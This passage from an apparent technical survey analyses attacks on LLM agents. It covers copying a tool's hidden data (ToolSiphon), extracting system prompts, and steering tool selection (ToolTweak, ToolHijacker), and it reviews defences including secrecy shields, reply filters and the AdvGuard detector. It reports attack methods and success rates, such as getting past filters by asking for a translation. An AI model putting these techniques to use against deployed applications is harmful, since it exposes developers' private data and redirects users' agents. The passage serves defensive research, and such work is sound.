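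More surprisingly, badly damaged descriptions gave slightly lower coverage than no phrases at all (the last row), but much higher reconstruction. This is probably because the bad phrases narrowed the range of questions, while most questions still reached the right tool. Without phrases, the attack collected many real records but also much irrelevant material.

The published scores allow a rough estimate of how many records the version without phrases produced. On the email data, its records averaged 0.15 for wording and 0.33 for meaning. If it produced M records, their total quality is at most M × √(0.15 × 0.33), or about 0.22M. The reconstruction score is twice the total quality divided by 200 + M, so it can reach the reported 0.27 only if M is at least about 300. The source had 200 records, and only 84 of them counted as recovered.

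Even this version used some documentation. According to the instructions in the ToolSiphon paper's appendix, one of the attacker's helper models receives the target tool's function and picks out only the relevant details from each answer. Another receives the tool's description, splits the answers into records and discards whatever doesn't fit. The 38% is therefore the result for an attacker who writes questions without descriptions but still uses one to sort the answers. An attacker without any description might do worse.

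The same instructions make the damage test harder to interpret, because the researchers don't say whether they also damaged the text that these two helpers received. If the helpers received an intact description, the attack had more information than its questions suggest, and the 55% and 57% overstate what an attacker with only damaged text could achieve.

### More text or better text

Several other tests suggest that a few distinctive phrases help an attacker more than a large amount of text. One test varied the number of shadow tools. The figures are again averages for health, email and law.

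| Shadow tools | Coverage | Similarity of wording | Similarity of meaning | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.7% | 58.0% | 61.7% | 51.3% |
| 3 | 65.0% | 68.0% | 79.7% | 63.7% |
| 5 | 65.7% | 76.3% | 89.3% | 68.3% |
| 7 | 66.0% | 74.0% | 90.0% | 69.7% |
| 10 | 67.7% | 68.0% | 82.3% | 69.3% |

Using five shadow tools instead of one raised reconstruction by 17 points, but adding more barely improved it. With ten, similarity of wording and meaning fell. The choice of model to invent the shadow tools made little difference, with average reconstruction ranging from 65.7% to 70.7% across five models.

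With real descriptions of the other tools, average reconstruction rose from 72.0% with three phrases from the target's description to 75.3% with five, then fell to 62.7% with seven. Coverage hardly changed. The sixth and seventh phrases have lower values of m, so they are more likely to describe what several tools do and can draw in records from the wrong source.

The attacker also needs the right tools for comparison. Lowering the similarity threshold from 0.7 to 0.5 let in less relevant tools and reduced reconstruction from 75.3% to 66.7%. Raising it to 0.9 excluded useful tools and reduced reconstruction to 47.3%, below the result with badly damaged descriptions. If no related tool passes the threshold, the attack can't lower the scores of phrases that other tools share. In the legal example, "search by statute" would then rise from last place to second and replace "search by company"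 in the attacker's questions.

These results suggest that a detailed tool description helps this attack if it includes what distinguishes the tool. A long description that mostly repeats what other tools do may be less useful than one good sentence. The four kinds of damage don't test this directly, because they changed the amount of text and its accuracy together. A cleaner experiment would compare descriptions of equal length that differ only in how distinctive they are.

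Real documentation also has different faults from the simulated ones. In *From Docs to Descriptions*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 10,831 Model Context Protocol servers and found wrong parameter meanings in 3,449 and missing descriptions of what a tool returns in 3,093. *More Vulnerable than You Think* (2025) reports that many tool documents on RapidAPI, a marketplace for APIs, are incomplete. These faults would hardly affect ToolSiphon, which doesn't use parameters, but a vague or false description of what a tool does could.

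A false description might do less harm than the damage test suggests, because in that test the attacker had corrupted text while the agent presumably still had the correct version. With a public server, both may read the same faulty description. If it wrongly says that the case tool finds statutes, the agent may send statute questions there too. The attacker would then understand how the agent chooses its tools, despite being wrong about the data.

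### Not knowing the subject

Zang and colleagues always let the attacker know roughly what the target tool does. *Connect the Dots* includes a test in which the attacker knows less, though on RAG systems that have no competing tools. The attacker asked the system one general question about its field, had a model turn the answer into a topic of three to eight words, and started from that topic. The table gives coverage after 1,000 questions.

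| Collection | RAGCrawler, topic known | RAGCrawler, topic guessed | IKEA, topic known | IKEA, topic guessed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 research | 49.4% | 42.6% | 16.1% | 39.1% |
| Computer science papers | 66.1% | 61.3% | 51.3% | 10.8% |
| Consumer health | 79.7% | 82.5% | 50.3% | 53.6% |
| Patient consultations | 80.7% | 75.5% | 68.7% | 70.5% |

Some of the guesses were poor, such as relationship marketing and technology for the computer science papers. IKEA's coverage of that collection fell from 51% to 11%, but RAGCrawler's fell by only about five points. RAGCrawler builds a map of the people, things and relationships mentioned in the answers and uses it to choose later questions, so a bad starting topic matters less as the attack goes on.

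ToolSiphon also learns from answers, so it might recover from a bad start in the same way. But every question in a RAG system searches the same collection, whereas in an agent with ten tools, a question about relationship marketing could go to a marketing tool, and the attacker would learn from the wrong source.

### Crowded agents, strict parameters and large sources

Zang and colleagues also made the agents themselves harder to attack. First they replaced unrelated tools with related ones, until nine of the ten tools did similar jobs. Coverage and reconstruction fell in most cases, and levelled off at about seven related tools. Adding unrelated tools, up to a total of 20, had little effect. So the number of overlapping tools is a better guide to how hard a product is to attack than the total number of tools.

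Average coverage also fell by about 7 points when the target tool had five parameters, or when it had strict rules about what each parameter could contain. ToolSiphon's attacker doesn't know the parameters, so a question may lack something the tool requires. A tool with three loosely defined parameters was no harder to attack than a simpler one, and reconstruction rose slightly, perhaps because the attacker had more ways to search.

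The size of the source also limits how much an attacker can copy. With the budget still at 200 questions, coverage stayed roughly stable as the source grew from 200 to 500 records. If it was still near 70% at 500 records, the attacker was copying around 350 of them, almost two per question. Coverage declined at 700 and 1,000 records because each answer can hold only a limited amount of text. Our legal assistant is advertised as having millions of court decisions, so an attacker with 200 questions could take a few hundred of them at most, however good the documentation was.

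The attack stayed effective when GPT-5.4 or DeepSeek V4 Flash ran the agent instead of Gemini 3 Flash, although results for the databases varied more. It also worked on agents that review and revise their own answers. On some datasets these agents leaked more, possibly because each revision gives the model another chance to change its search.

Finally, the researchers tested three commercial services for building agents: OpenAI's GPTs, Coze and Dify. They set up private agents with the same data and tools as before, and instructed them not to disclose their sources. The attack worked on all three services, though less well on GPTs for some datasets, so the services' own software doesn't stop it. But the researchers had written the tools and knew what they did, so the tests don't show how well the attack would work against another company's product. An outsider would have to work from a store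 listing such as "Search millions of court decisions", and nobody has measured how much worse that is than the descriptions used here.

### When two tools do the same thing

ToolSiphon depends on the target being different from its neighbours. To test this, Zang and colleagues replaced one or both of the related tools with tools that had the same function as the target but different records and differently worded descriptions. These are the averages for health, email and law.

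| Tools identical in function to the target | Coverage, other descriptions known | Reconstruction, other descriptions known | Coverage, shadow tools | Reconstruction, shadow tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 75% | 65% | 68% |
| One | 42% | 31% | 33% | 23% |
| Two | 23% | 13% | 16% | 8% |

Complete and accurate documentation couldn't prevent this failure. If two tools do the same job, every phrase that fits one also fits the other, so m is close to zero for every such phrase. With two identical tools added, coverage fell to about a third of its original level, roughly what we would expect if the agent divided the questions evenly among the three. Reconstruction fell further because records from the other tools entered the copy, and the attacker couldn't tell which tool a record came from.

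An attacker who wants one publisher's collection of court decisions can't separate it from another's. This matters less if the attacker is building a rival legal assistant, because they could keep the decisions from both.

Tool schemas might help distinguish such tools. *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (Li, Qiao and Gao, 2026) tested five models on pairs of tools that did the same job but differed in one piece of text. Differences in parameters changed the models' choices more than differences in names or descriptions. When one of two email tools had a recipient field named `recipient_id` instead of `to`, the models chose that tool only 1% to 10% of the time. When a request included a CC recipient, which only one tool could accept, all five models chose that tool.

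Neither version of ToolSiphon gives the attacker the tools' names or parameters. If only one of two case-search tools could filter by judge, an attacker who had recovered the schemas could probably reach that tool each time by asking about a particular judge's decisions. Zang's team didn't test an attacker with schemas, so it isn't known how much of the lost coverage the schemas would restore.

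## How much an attacker needs to know

The damage tests on ToolSiphon measured how much documentation helped one attack. A counting argument gives the minimum number of questions any attacker must ask and how far documentation can lower that minimum.

### Counting the possible texts

Suppose a version of our legal assistant never writes to the user. It only acts, by opening a page or clicking a button, and an attacker can tell ten of its actions apart. If it always reacts to the same question in the same way, one question sorts the possible hidden texts into at most ten groups, one for each action. Another question splits each group into at most ten smaller ones, even if the attacker chooses it after seeing the first action. So n questions separate at most 10ⁿ texts. More generally, if each question has k distinguishable outcomes and M texts are possible, an attacker who wants to be sure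 of finding the right one needs

kⁿ ≥ M, which means n ≥ log M / log k

If M is 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, the attacker needs at least seven questions, because six can distinguish only 10⁶, or 1,000,000, texts. Suppose the attacker learns 12 yes-or-no facts about the assistant from the help pages, and each fact halves the possibilities. That leaves 2⁸, or 256, texts, which lowers the minimum from seven questions to three.

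The saving looks small because the formula assumes ideal questions, each of which splits the remaining texts into ten nearly equal groups. Some secrets don't allow such questions. With the keyword described earlier that turned a historian into a futurist, for example, a wrong guess eliminates only one word. An attacker facing 2²⁰ possible keywords might need more than a million guesses, but would need at most 255 if documentation narrowed the list to 256. The bound is therefore only a minimum. Real attacks can take far more questions, and documentation can save far more of them than the formula predicts.

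### Noisy answers

Models don't always react to the same question in the same way. Information theory handles this by measuring uncertainty in bits. The entropy of the hidden text, H(T), is the attacker's uncertainty at the start. It equals log₂ M when M texts are equally likely, so 2²⁰ texts give 20 bits. The conditional entropy H(T | Z) is the average uncertainty that remains after the attacker sees an answer Z. The difference between them is the mutual information, the number of bits that the answer reveals:

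I = H(T) − H(T | Z) = H(Z) − H(Z | T)

The right-hand side is easier to calculate for our assistant. If its ten actions are equally common, H(Z) is log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. Without noise, the hidden text fully determines the action, so H(Z | T) is zero and each action reveals 3.32 bits. If the assistant instead takes the action its instructions call for only 70% of the time, and otherwise takes one of the other nine at random, H(Z | T) is 1.83 bits and each action reveals at most 1.49 bits.

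Fano's inequality converts these bits into a number of questions. If the attacker names the wrong text with probability at most ε, the remaining uncertainty is at most 1 + ε log₂ M bits. Since n answers reveal at most nI bits, with I now standing for the most that any one question can reveal, the attacker needs

n ≥ ((1 − ε) log₂ M − 1) / I

*Bits Leaked per Query* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2025) applies this inequality to attacks on language models. For our noisy assistant, an attacker who accepts a 10% risk of error needs at least 12 questions if there are 2²⁰ possible texts and at least five if there are 2⁸. The noise raises both minimums and increases the number of questions that documentation saves from four to seven.

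The limit still applies when the attacker chooses each question based on earlier answers. *Noisy group testing via spatial coupling* (2024) proves a similar result for group testing, where a laboratory looks for a few infected people by testing pooled samples. *Non-adaptive probabilistic group testing with noisy measurements* (2011) gives the limit for yes-or-no results. If 11% of results are wrong, each one reveals at most half a bit, so the laboratory needs about twice as many tests as it would with error-free results.

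Documentation often makes some texts more likely without ruling any out. The starting uncertainty is then H(T) instead of log₂ M, and the numerator becomes H(T) − 1 − ε log₂ M. For example, after reading a vague help page, an attacker might assign a 50% chance to the text being one of 256, with the other 50% spread evenly over the rest of the million. H(T) is then 15 bits, and the attacker needs at least nine questions with the noisy assistant. That is three fewer than without the page, whereas a page that ruled out everything but the 256 would reduce the minimum by seven.

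Kaneko and Baldwin mostly use a shorter formula, log₂(1/ε) / I, which leaves out M. It can't measure the value of documentation, because it gives the same minimum for 256 texts as for a million. (With only two possible texts it can even be wrong, since one clear yes-or-no answer settles the matter however small ε is.)

### Long answers, refusals and inventions

The counting bound also limits what short replies can reveal about a long prompt. Suppose the attacker knows only the prompt's length, and every reply stops at 20 tokens. The prompt and the replies use the same vocabulary, so its size cancels out, and recovering a 500-token prompt requires at least 500/20 = 25 replies. A 4,000-token prompt requires at least 200. If replies can run to 500 tokens, the minimums are one and eight.

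An attacker who sees only the application's actions is much worse off. Suppose knowledge of English and of typical prompts leaves 1,000 bits of uncertainty about a 500-token prompt. With ten possible actions and no noise, identifying the exact text takes at least 302 questions. If a public tool schema removed 400 of those bits, the minimum would fall to 181, so documentation is useful when the application reveals little else.

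The bound hardly matters when the application writes long replies. *System Prompt Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2025) defines the attacker's goal as a single reply containing only the exact prompt. Many of the skill-stealing requests described earlier got a complete file in one reply.

Refusals and invented prompts limit what an attacker can learn. A refusal reads much the same whatever the hidden text is, so it reveals almost nothing about it. An invented prompt may be long and detailed, but it reveals nothing if it doesn't depend on the real one. Asking more questions of the same kind won't help, so the attacker has to find a request that makes the reply depend on the hidden text. Knowing the text's subject may not help with that.

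Kaneko and Baldwin tested how the number of queries an attack needs changes with the information in each reply. They ran three kinds of attack on seven models: extracting system prompts, jailbreaking, and recovering text that a model had been trained to forget. An extraction counted as a success if its ROUGE-L score reached 0.80. Attackers needed about a thousand queries when they saw only the answers, about a hundred when they also saw token probabilities, and a few dozen when they saw the model's reasoning. For attacks that adapted to earlier replies, doubling the information per reply roughly halved the number of queries needed. Attacks that only paraphrased a fixed list of requests needed far more queries and showed no such pattern, presumably because they did not use the replies.

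A thousand queries is far more than the few turns JustAsk needed, but JustAsk's standard of evidence for success was much weaker, and the thousand-query figure covers all three kinds of attack. The researchers also estimated how much each reply revealed about whether the attack had succeeded, not about the wording of the prompt. Their results are good evidence that extra outputs help attackers who adapt, but don't test the bound on hidden text.

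### Getting an agent to choose a tool

The bound is a minimum for ideal attackers, so it doesn't measure how much less effective a real attack becomes when the attacker knows less. Two experiments vary the attacker's knowledge directly, though their attacks target an agent's choice of tool instead of its hidden text. In both, the attacker publishes a tool and wants agents to call it over competing tools.

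*ToolTweak* (Sneh, Yan and colleagues, 2025) used a model to rewrite the name and description of the attacker's tool over ten rounds. In each round, the researchers gave an agent 100 user requests, then told the model how often the agent had chosen the tool before the next rewrite. The agent chose among five real tools that did the same job, so an even split would give each about 20% of the requests. The researchers varied the attacker's knowledge in tests on DeepSeek's chat model.

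| What the attacker knew | Attacker's tool chosen |
|---|---|
| No attack | 20.2% |
| Only how often the agent chose the tool | about 60% |
| Its own tool, but no rivals | about 73% |
| All five tools and two sample requests | 74.4% |
| All five tools and ten sample requests | 81.6% |

The least informed attacker improved about two-thirds as much as the fully informed one. But it still got feedback after every round, which someone attacking a product from outside might not get. The reported rate is also the best of ten rounds on the same requests, so luck may have raised it a little, though a 40-point increase is far too large to be luck alone.

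A simpler comparison suggests that knowledge mattered even less. The researchers also added the same short passage of praise to each tool's description in turn, using no facts about the requests or the rival tools. This fixed text beat the fully informed attack on five of the six models tested. On Grok 3 Mini, the agent chose the praised tool 89.5% of the time, compared with 50.7% for ToolTweak. The exception was DeepSeek, where the fixed text reached 68.7% but still beat the least informed version of ToolTweak.

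The counting bound doesn't prevent this. The share of 100 requests can take 101 values, so each round reveals at most 6.7 bits, and ten rounds reveal at most 67. That could be far too little to identify a particular hidden description, but the attacker only needs to find any one of a huge number of persuasive descriptions.

### Inventing what the attacker can't see

*Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) introduces ToolHijacker, an attack that works without feedback from the target agent. The agent retrieves from its library the five tools whose descriptions best match the user's request, and its model then picks one. The attacker knows the kind of task it wants its tool to be picked for, but can't see the library or send the agent messages. It therefore invents user requests and competing tools, and tests its malicious tool description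 on its own retriever and model.

The attacker's tool description has one part that resembles the requests, so that the agent retrieves the tool, and another that gets the model to pick it. The researchers tested two ways of writing these parts. In the gradient-free version, a model writes and revises ordinary sentences. The gradient-based version changes individual tokens using gradients from the attacker's own model. When GPT-4o ran the agent, the gradient-free version got it to choose the attacker's tool for 96% of requests with a library of 199 tools, and 85% with a library of 9,650.

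The number of invented requests mattered a lot for one version and very little for the other. These results come from a single task on GPT-4o.

| Invented requests | Gradient-based | Gradient-free |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | at least 92% |
| 5 | 95% | 99% |
| 7 | 98% | at least 92% |

Even with one invented request, the agent retrieved the malicious tool every time, so the 32% result was weak because the model often didn't pick the tool. The token changes probably fitted the wording of that request too closely, while ordinary sentences about the task also suited other wordings. The same lack of knowledge can therefore greatly weaken one method while barely affecting another.

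Success also depended on how many rival tools the attacker invented to prepare against. With only one, success fell as the agent retrieved more real tools, by 16 points for the gradient-free version and 50 points for the gradient-based one. With at least four, success held up. The real library had four or five suitable tools for each task, so four invented rivals gave the attacker a realistic amount of competition. Zang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they varied the number of shadow tools. In both attacks, a handful of plausible invented tools replaced much of what the attacker would have learned from real documentation.

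The attacker didn't need to know which model ran the agent either. Shi and colleagues tried eight models as the attacker's own. With each one, the gradient-free version's average success rate across eight target models was between 95% and 99.5%. The gradient-based version was less reliable. When the attacker used Llama 2 7B, its success rate averaged 81%, and it captured only 34% of requests from an agent running Llama 3 70B.

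An attacker who knows the category of task also seems to gain little from knowing exactly how users will phrase their requests. *ToolFlood* (2026) describes an attack that fills the agent's shortlist with malicious tools, so the model may never see the legitimate ones. Rewriting the users' requests in six different ways changed the attack's success rate by at most 2 points.

### Relearning documentation by using the tools

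Calling a tool correctly requires more exact knowledge than getting an agent to choose one. *OpaqueToolsBench* (Hallinan, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) studied whether agents could recover that knowledge after the documentation was removed. Its setting differs from an attack because the agents could call the tools directly and see every result and error message, whereas an outsider may see only final answers.

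In the main test, each task came with about three tools. The researchers replaced the tools' names with generic labels such as `function_1` and removed the descriptions and parameter names. With their method, ToolObserver, the agent attempts the task, a second model reads what happened and writes new documentation, and the agent tries again. Starting with only the generic labels, ToolObserver with GPT-5 completed 80% of the tasks, compared with 44% for an older method that tests each tool separately before starting the task.

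The next table shows how many rounds of learning ToolObserver needed with GPT-5, and how closely the documentation it wrote matched the original.

| Starting documentation | Rounds | Similarity of meaning | Overlap in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic labels only | 3.44 | 0.44 | 0.21 |
| Labels and descriptions | 2.66 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| Labels and parameter names | 2.22 | 0.71 | 0.40 |

Better starting documentation saved the agent about one round out of three, but it had a larger effect on how closely the agent's own documentation matched the original. Starting from labels alone, the agent learned to use most of the tools but wrote documentation that only weakly resembled the original. An attacker may therefore be able to use a tool without recovering its description, and a correct call is poor evidence that the attacker has the developer's text.

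The 80% is also a generous estimate of what an outsider could do, because the agent had the user's request, knew that one of a few tools would satisfy it, and saw the errors when it guessed wrong. On a subset of tasks with multiple functions, the same combination of models completed 64%.

Some details are hard to learn from results even with direct access. In another test, the agent played chess by choosing among three undocumented programs of different strengths. It picked the strongest every time when given the original descriptions, but only 29% of the time, slightly less than chance, when given descriptions learned from 200 sample positions. The learned descriptions distinguished the programs by style of play, such as attacking or defending, and never by strength. Someone inferring a hidden tool description from an application's answers could make the same mistake and describe in detail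 differences that don't exist.

### Gradual decline or sharp failure

The knowledge an attacker needs depends on how exact the result has to be.

| Task | Most useful knowledge | Evidence on doing without it |
|---|---|---|
| Get a model to recite its prompt | Which kinds of request the model answers | General requests often work, but no test varies the documentation |
| Copy the data behind a tool | What distinguishes that tool from the others | Results worsen gradually |
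| Get an agent to choose a tool | The kind of task | Feedback or invented examples replace most of it |
| Call a tool directly | Parameter names and formats | Calls fail until errors reveal them |
| Identify a text from visible actions | Anything that rules out candidates | Only the counting bound |

Most of the attacks measured weaken gradually as the attacker knows less. ToolTweak lost about 20 points when the attacker went from full knowledge to almost none, and ToolSiphon weakened steadily as its descriptions got worse. The gradient-based version of ToolHijacker fell more steeply, but the published figures don't establish a point at which it suddenly failed. An experiment that tests only a few levels of knowledge could easily miss such a point.

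When Hallinan and colleagues gave agents a tool's description but no parameter names, the agents completed none of the tasks because they kept calling the tools without any arguments. After ToolObserver used feedback to fill in the missing details, accuracy reached 0.86, compared with 0.95 for the original documentation. A missing parameter name is therefore an absolute obstacle only for someone who can't see the errors.

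The counting bound also predicts failure for an attacker who sees only the application's actions and can ask few questions. If M texts are equally likely and the application responds to each question with one of k actions, the chance of naming the right text after n questions is at most kⁿ/M. With ten actions and three questions, the chance is at most 1,000/M.

| Possible texts | Highest possible chance of success |
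|---|---|
| 2⁸ | 100% |
| 2¹⁰ | 98% |
| 2¹² | 24% |
| 2¹⁶ | 1.5% |
| 2²⁰ | 0.1% |

Once there are more than about 1,000 candidate texts, each further yes-or-no fact the attacker doesn't know halves their best possible chance of success. A help page that settled four such facts could raise that chance from 1.5% to 24%. None of the experiments above tests this prediction, because none varies the documentation while limiting the attacker to a few visible actions.

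## Defences and what they take away from the attacker

A developer who wants to protect hidden text can make the model less willing to disclose it, block replies that contain it, cut off users who keep asking, publish less about the product, or keep valuable information out of the text. No single defence works against every attack. For example, telling the model to keep its system prompt secret does little against prompt inversion, in which the attacker never asks for the prompt.

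### Making the model less willing

The simplest defence is a sentence telling the model not to reveal its instructions. Zheng and colleagues compared this ban with a longer, attack-aware text that lists extraction strategies and explains how to recognise and answer them. They attacked four models with known system prompts and measured the embedding similarity between the extracted text and the original.

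| Model | No defence | Plain ban | Attack-aware text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.65 |

On average, the plain ban lowered similarity by 6.0% and the attack-aware text by 18.4%. The developer pays for the longer text as input with every message, and it can only describe attacks its writer knows about.

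Similarity stayed above 0.5 on every model, and Zheng and colleagues conclude that attackers can still extract substantial information. But similarity can stay high after a defence removes most of the useful details, as it did when Li and colleagues told a model to keep its instructions secret.

Wang and colleagues put defensive text inside the skill they were protecting. A warning at the start of the skill reduced the exact-match rate of the plainest requests from 48% to 18%, and warnings at both ends reduced it to 22%. A longer text, SkillGuard-5, defines what is protected, states that users can't override the rule, and treats translations, paraphrases and detailed summaries as disclosure. It also instructs the model to refuse briefly and to keep helping with ordinary requests. No strategy obtained an exact copy from a skill with this text, but the text reduced paraphrased leaks much less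 than exact copies.

The wording of a secrecy rule can affect how often a prompt leaks, even when the rule itself stays the same. Sahu and colleagues had a reasoning model rewrite each system prompt before use, turning a loose request for secrecy into numbered rules that override any request about format. The next table shows how often the prompt leaked, at least in part, when it was requested as a structured file, such as a configuration file.

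| Model | Original wording | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 98% | 67% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 96% | 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 74% | 11% |
| Llama 3 8B | 96% | 76% |

The rewriting happens once, so it adds no delay for users. But the model that rewrote the prompts also judged whether they leaked, and the researchers didn't measure whether the stricter prompts made ordinary answers worse.

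Jawad and Brunel (2025), in *PSM*, did measure this. Their method has a model search for a short protective passage, called a shield, and adds it to the end of the system prompt, because models tend to give recent instructions more weight. Each candidate shield S gets a score that combines leakage L with usefulness U, and lower scores are better:

score(S) = L(S) + 100 × max(0, 0.9 − U(S))

Suppose one shield has a leakage of 0.60 and a usefulness of 0.95, and another has a leakage of 0.45 and a usefulness of 0.85. Their scores are 0.60 and 5.45. The search selects the first shield, which has the lower score even though it leaks more, because the second reduces the product's usefulness too much.

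The search calculates leakage from 50 test attacks. If rₐ is the share of the prompt's words that attack a recovers in order, then

L = (1/10) ln Σₐ exp(10 rₐ)

L is a smooth version of the worst result among the 50 attacks. Even when no attack recovers anything, L is ln(50)/10, or 0.39. The search can stop once L is below 0.65 and usefulness is at least 0.9. A shield could meet the limit on L even if one attack recovered nearly 64% of the prompt, provided the other 49 recovered nothing.

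The shields did much better than a plain ban. Jawad and Brunel tested them on 30 application-style prompts and three small OpenAI models, using Raccoon's templates, which the search hadn't used. Without a defence, between 27% and 59% of attempts recovered the prompt's meaning, depending on the model. With a plain ban, 11% to 51% did, and with a shield, 4% to 8%.

Usefulness was between 99.7% and 114.8% of its original level. The measure compares answers with references written by GPT-4o, so a score well above 100% may only mean that the shield moved the answers closer to GPT-4o's style. The method requires many test queries for each prompt. Jawad and Brunel leave attacks that build up over a conversation to future work.

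ProxyPrompt replaces the system prompt instead of adding to it. According to Jawad and Brunel, it searches the model's internal numerical representation for a substitute that works for ordinary requests but is meaningless to anyone who extracts it. Developers who use a closed model through an API can't do this because they lack access to the model's internals. The application must also behave as before, so an attacker could presumably still infer the instructions from its answers.

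### Blocking requests and replies

A filter works outside the model it protects, so it can stop a leak even when that model would comply. Wang and colleagues used a second language model to filter each request before it reached the agent. The filter caught all 120 of their skill-stealing requests and blocked none of 120 ordinary ones.

This is an easy test because the harmless requests were explicitly harmless, such as asking for a skill recommendation. A real customer might ask our legal assistant how it decides which cases to cite, and a filter could reasonably treat that as either curiosity or extraction. A perfect score on 120 attacks also doesn't guarantee perfect detection, because a filter that missed 2% of attacks would still catch all 120 about 9% of the time.

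Wang and colleagues also built a reply filter called LAN. It blocks a reply that repeats enough of the skill's words, or if a model rates the share of the skill disclosed at 0.60 or more. LAN blocked every exact copy and no harmless replies. For the plainest requests, the average leakage ratio fell from 0.91 to 0.05. In the hardest case, which combined a hypothetical scenario with step-by-step reasoning, it fell only from 0.81 to 0.39. These drops are partly automatic, because LAN uses the same ratings to decide what to block.

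Translation is an obvious way around a filter that compares words, as the Japanese extraction from Bing Chat suggested. Jawad and Brunel tested this with a filter that blocks any reply containing five consecutive words of the system prompt. They ran Raccoon's templates first as written and then with a request for the answer in another language. The table shows how often the reply conveyed the prompt's meaning.

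| Model and request | No defence | Five-word filter | PSM shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, as written | 42% | 18% | 8% |
| GPT-5-mini, another language | 35% | 32% | 9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, as written | 59% | 3% | 5% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, another language | 59% | 48% | 6% |
| GPT-4o-mini, as written | 27% | 5% | 4% |
| GPT-4o-mini, another language | 17% | 11% | 3% |

On GPT-4.1-mini, the filter worked better than the shield when the attacker wanted the original wording, but far worse when the attacker accepted a translation. The filter could also block ordinary answers. Our legal assistant's prompt contains the words "a case or a section", so the filter would suppress a reply advising a lawyer to cite "a case or a section of the code".

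A filter based on meaning should handle translations better, but the evidence for LAN is unclear. Wang and colleagues asked for the skill in Chinese or in different words, and the replies had leakage ratios of 0.85 to 0.96. In their published results, LAN let almost all of these replies through, although its rule should have blocked any with a ratio of 0.60 or above. They blame permissive thresholds, but that can't explain the discrepancy. An exact-match filter reportedly removed nearly everything, although almost nothing matched exactly, so the two sets of figures may have been swapped.

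### One success is enough

Wang and colleagues stress that an attacker can try many variations cheaply and needs only one to succeed. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each independent attempt has a 2% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%, chance of succeeding at least once. The chance passes 50% after 35 attempts. To keep it below 5% over 100 attempts, the developer would have to reduce the per-attempt rate to about 0.05%, or one in 2,000. A defence that blocks 98% of attacks in a test may therefore offer little protection against a persistent attacker.

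This calculation applies to most of the results above, because they are averages over attempts. PSM's shields reduced the average success of Raccoon's 59 templates on GPT-4.1-mini to 5%. If the templates succeeded independently of each other, an attacker who tried all 59 would extract the prompt 95% of the time. Jawad and Brunel don't report how many of the 30 prompts leaked to at least one template, which is what a developer most needs to know.

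But attempts are rarely independent. If a model gives the same reply to the same message every time, repeating a failed message achieves nothing. Rewording it may not help much either, because the model may refuse every version for the same reason. Applications also differ in how easily they leak. Suppose one application in ten leaks on 20% of attempts and the other nine never leak. The average success rate is 2%, but after 100 attempts on each, the attacker has succeeded against almost exactly 10% of the applications, rather than the 87% expected if every attempt had an independent 2% chance.

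Dependence between attempts can also help the attacker, who may learn from each refusal and choose a better request next time. The formula assumes that the attacker recognises a success. An attacker with 99 invented prompts and one real one still has to work out which is real, so a defence that produces convincing false answers could be more useful than one would expect from its success rate.

### Watching for patterns across messages

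If repetition gives attackers their advantage, a developer can look for it. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) presents AdvGuard, which checks a user's messages for connections between them before they reach the model. It doesn't need the system prompt, the model's replies or access to the model's internals.

AdvGuard first rates each message from 0 to 1 for signs of extraction, and can block those above 0.8. It then compares each remaining message with the user's earlier ones and links it to the most similar one if their similarity passes a threshold, which the researchers set using 10,000 ordinary messages. Linked messages form groups, and each group's score is the sum of the similarities along its links.

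Thirty versions of one request joined by 29 links of 0.7 would score about 20. To decide whether a score is unusual, AdvGuard uses Grubbs' test, a standard test for outliers:

G = (highest score − mean score) / standard deviation

If nine other groups score 1 each, the mean is 2.9, the standard deviation is 6.0 and G is 2.85. The cutoff for ten groups is about 2.4, so AdvGuard would examine the large group further.

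A lawyer who asks 30 related questions about Acme's tax dispute could produce the same score. AdvGuard therefore passes unusual groups of messages to a small neural network, which uses the arrangement and strength of the links between the messages but not their words. For example, 30 messages might form a chain, each building on the last, or might all resemble one central message. If the network classifies the group as an attack, AdvGuard blocks the rest of the session.

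Nayan and colleagues tested AdvGuard on ordinary traffic mixed with messages from four attack methods, at a ratio of one attack message to nine ordinary ones. AdvGuard caught between 91% and 100% of the attack messages and wrongly flagged at most 3.4% of the ordinary ones. Its advantage over LLM Guard and Meta's PromptGuard, which judge each message separately, was largest on LeakAgent's messages. It caught at least 94% of these, compared with about 35% for PromptGuard and 72% for LLM Guard. When the ordinary traffic consisted of long conversations, AdvGuard caught every attack message and wrongly flagged between 1.3% and 3.4% of the ordinary ones.

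A false alarm rate of 3.4% would be a serious problem for a product with few attackers. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 messages are attacks and AdvGuard catches 95 of them. It would also flag about 3,400 ordinary messages, so fewer than 3% of its alarms would be real. Some of the false alarms would end a paying customer's session. The false alarm rate was close to zero for several kinds of traffic, so developers would need to measure it on their own users. AdvGuard adds a small delay, averaging 33 milliseconds per message.

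PLeak and LeakAgent were also tested against four open models with various defences in place. These are the results for LeakAgent on Qwen 2.5, the model on which it did best.

| Defence | Exact copies | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 0.94 |
| Warnings before and after the user's message | 93% | 0.91 |
| Output filter | 19% | 0.66 |
| Prompt Obfuscation (a disguised substitute prompt) | 4% | 0.61 |
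| PromptKeeper (detects leaks and rewrites the reply) | 0% | 0.34 |
| AdvGuard | 1% | 0.52 |

PromptKeeper did better than AdvGuard here, but it needs access to the reply and more control over how the model generates it. The ROUGE-L of 0.52 also shows that an attacker can get much of the wording past AdvGuard without an exact copy. PLeak and LeakAgent adjust to the target's replies, but they were not designed to avoid this detector.

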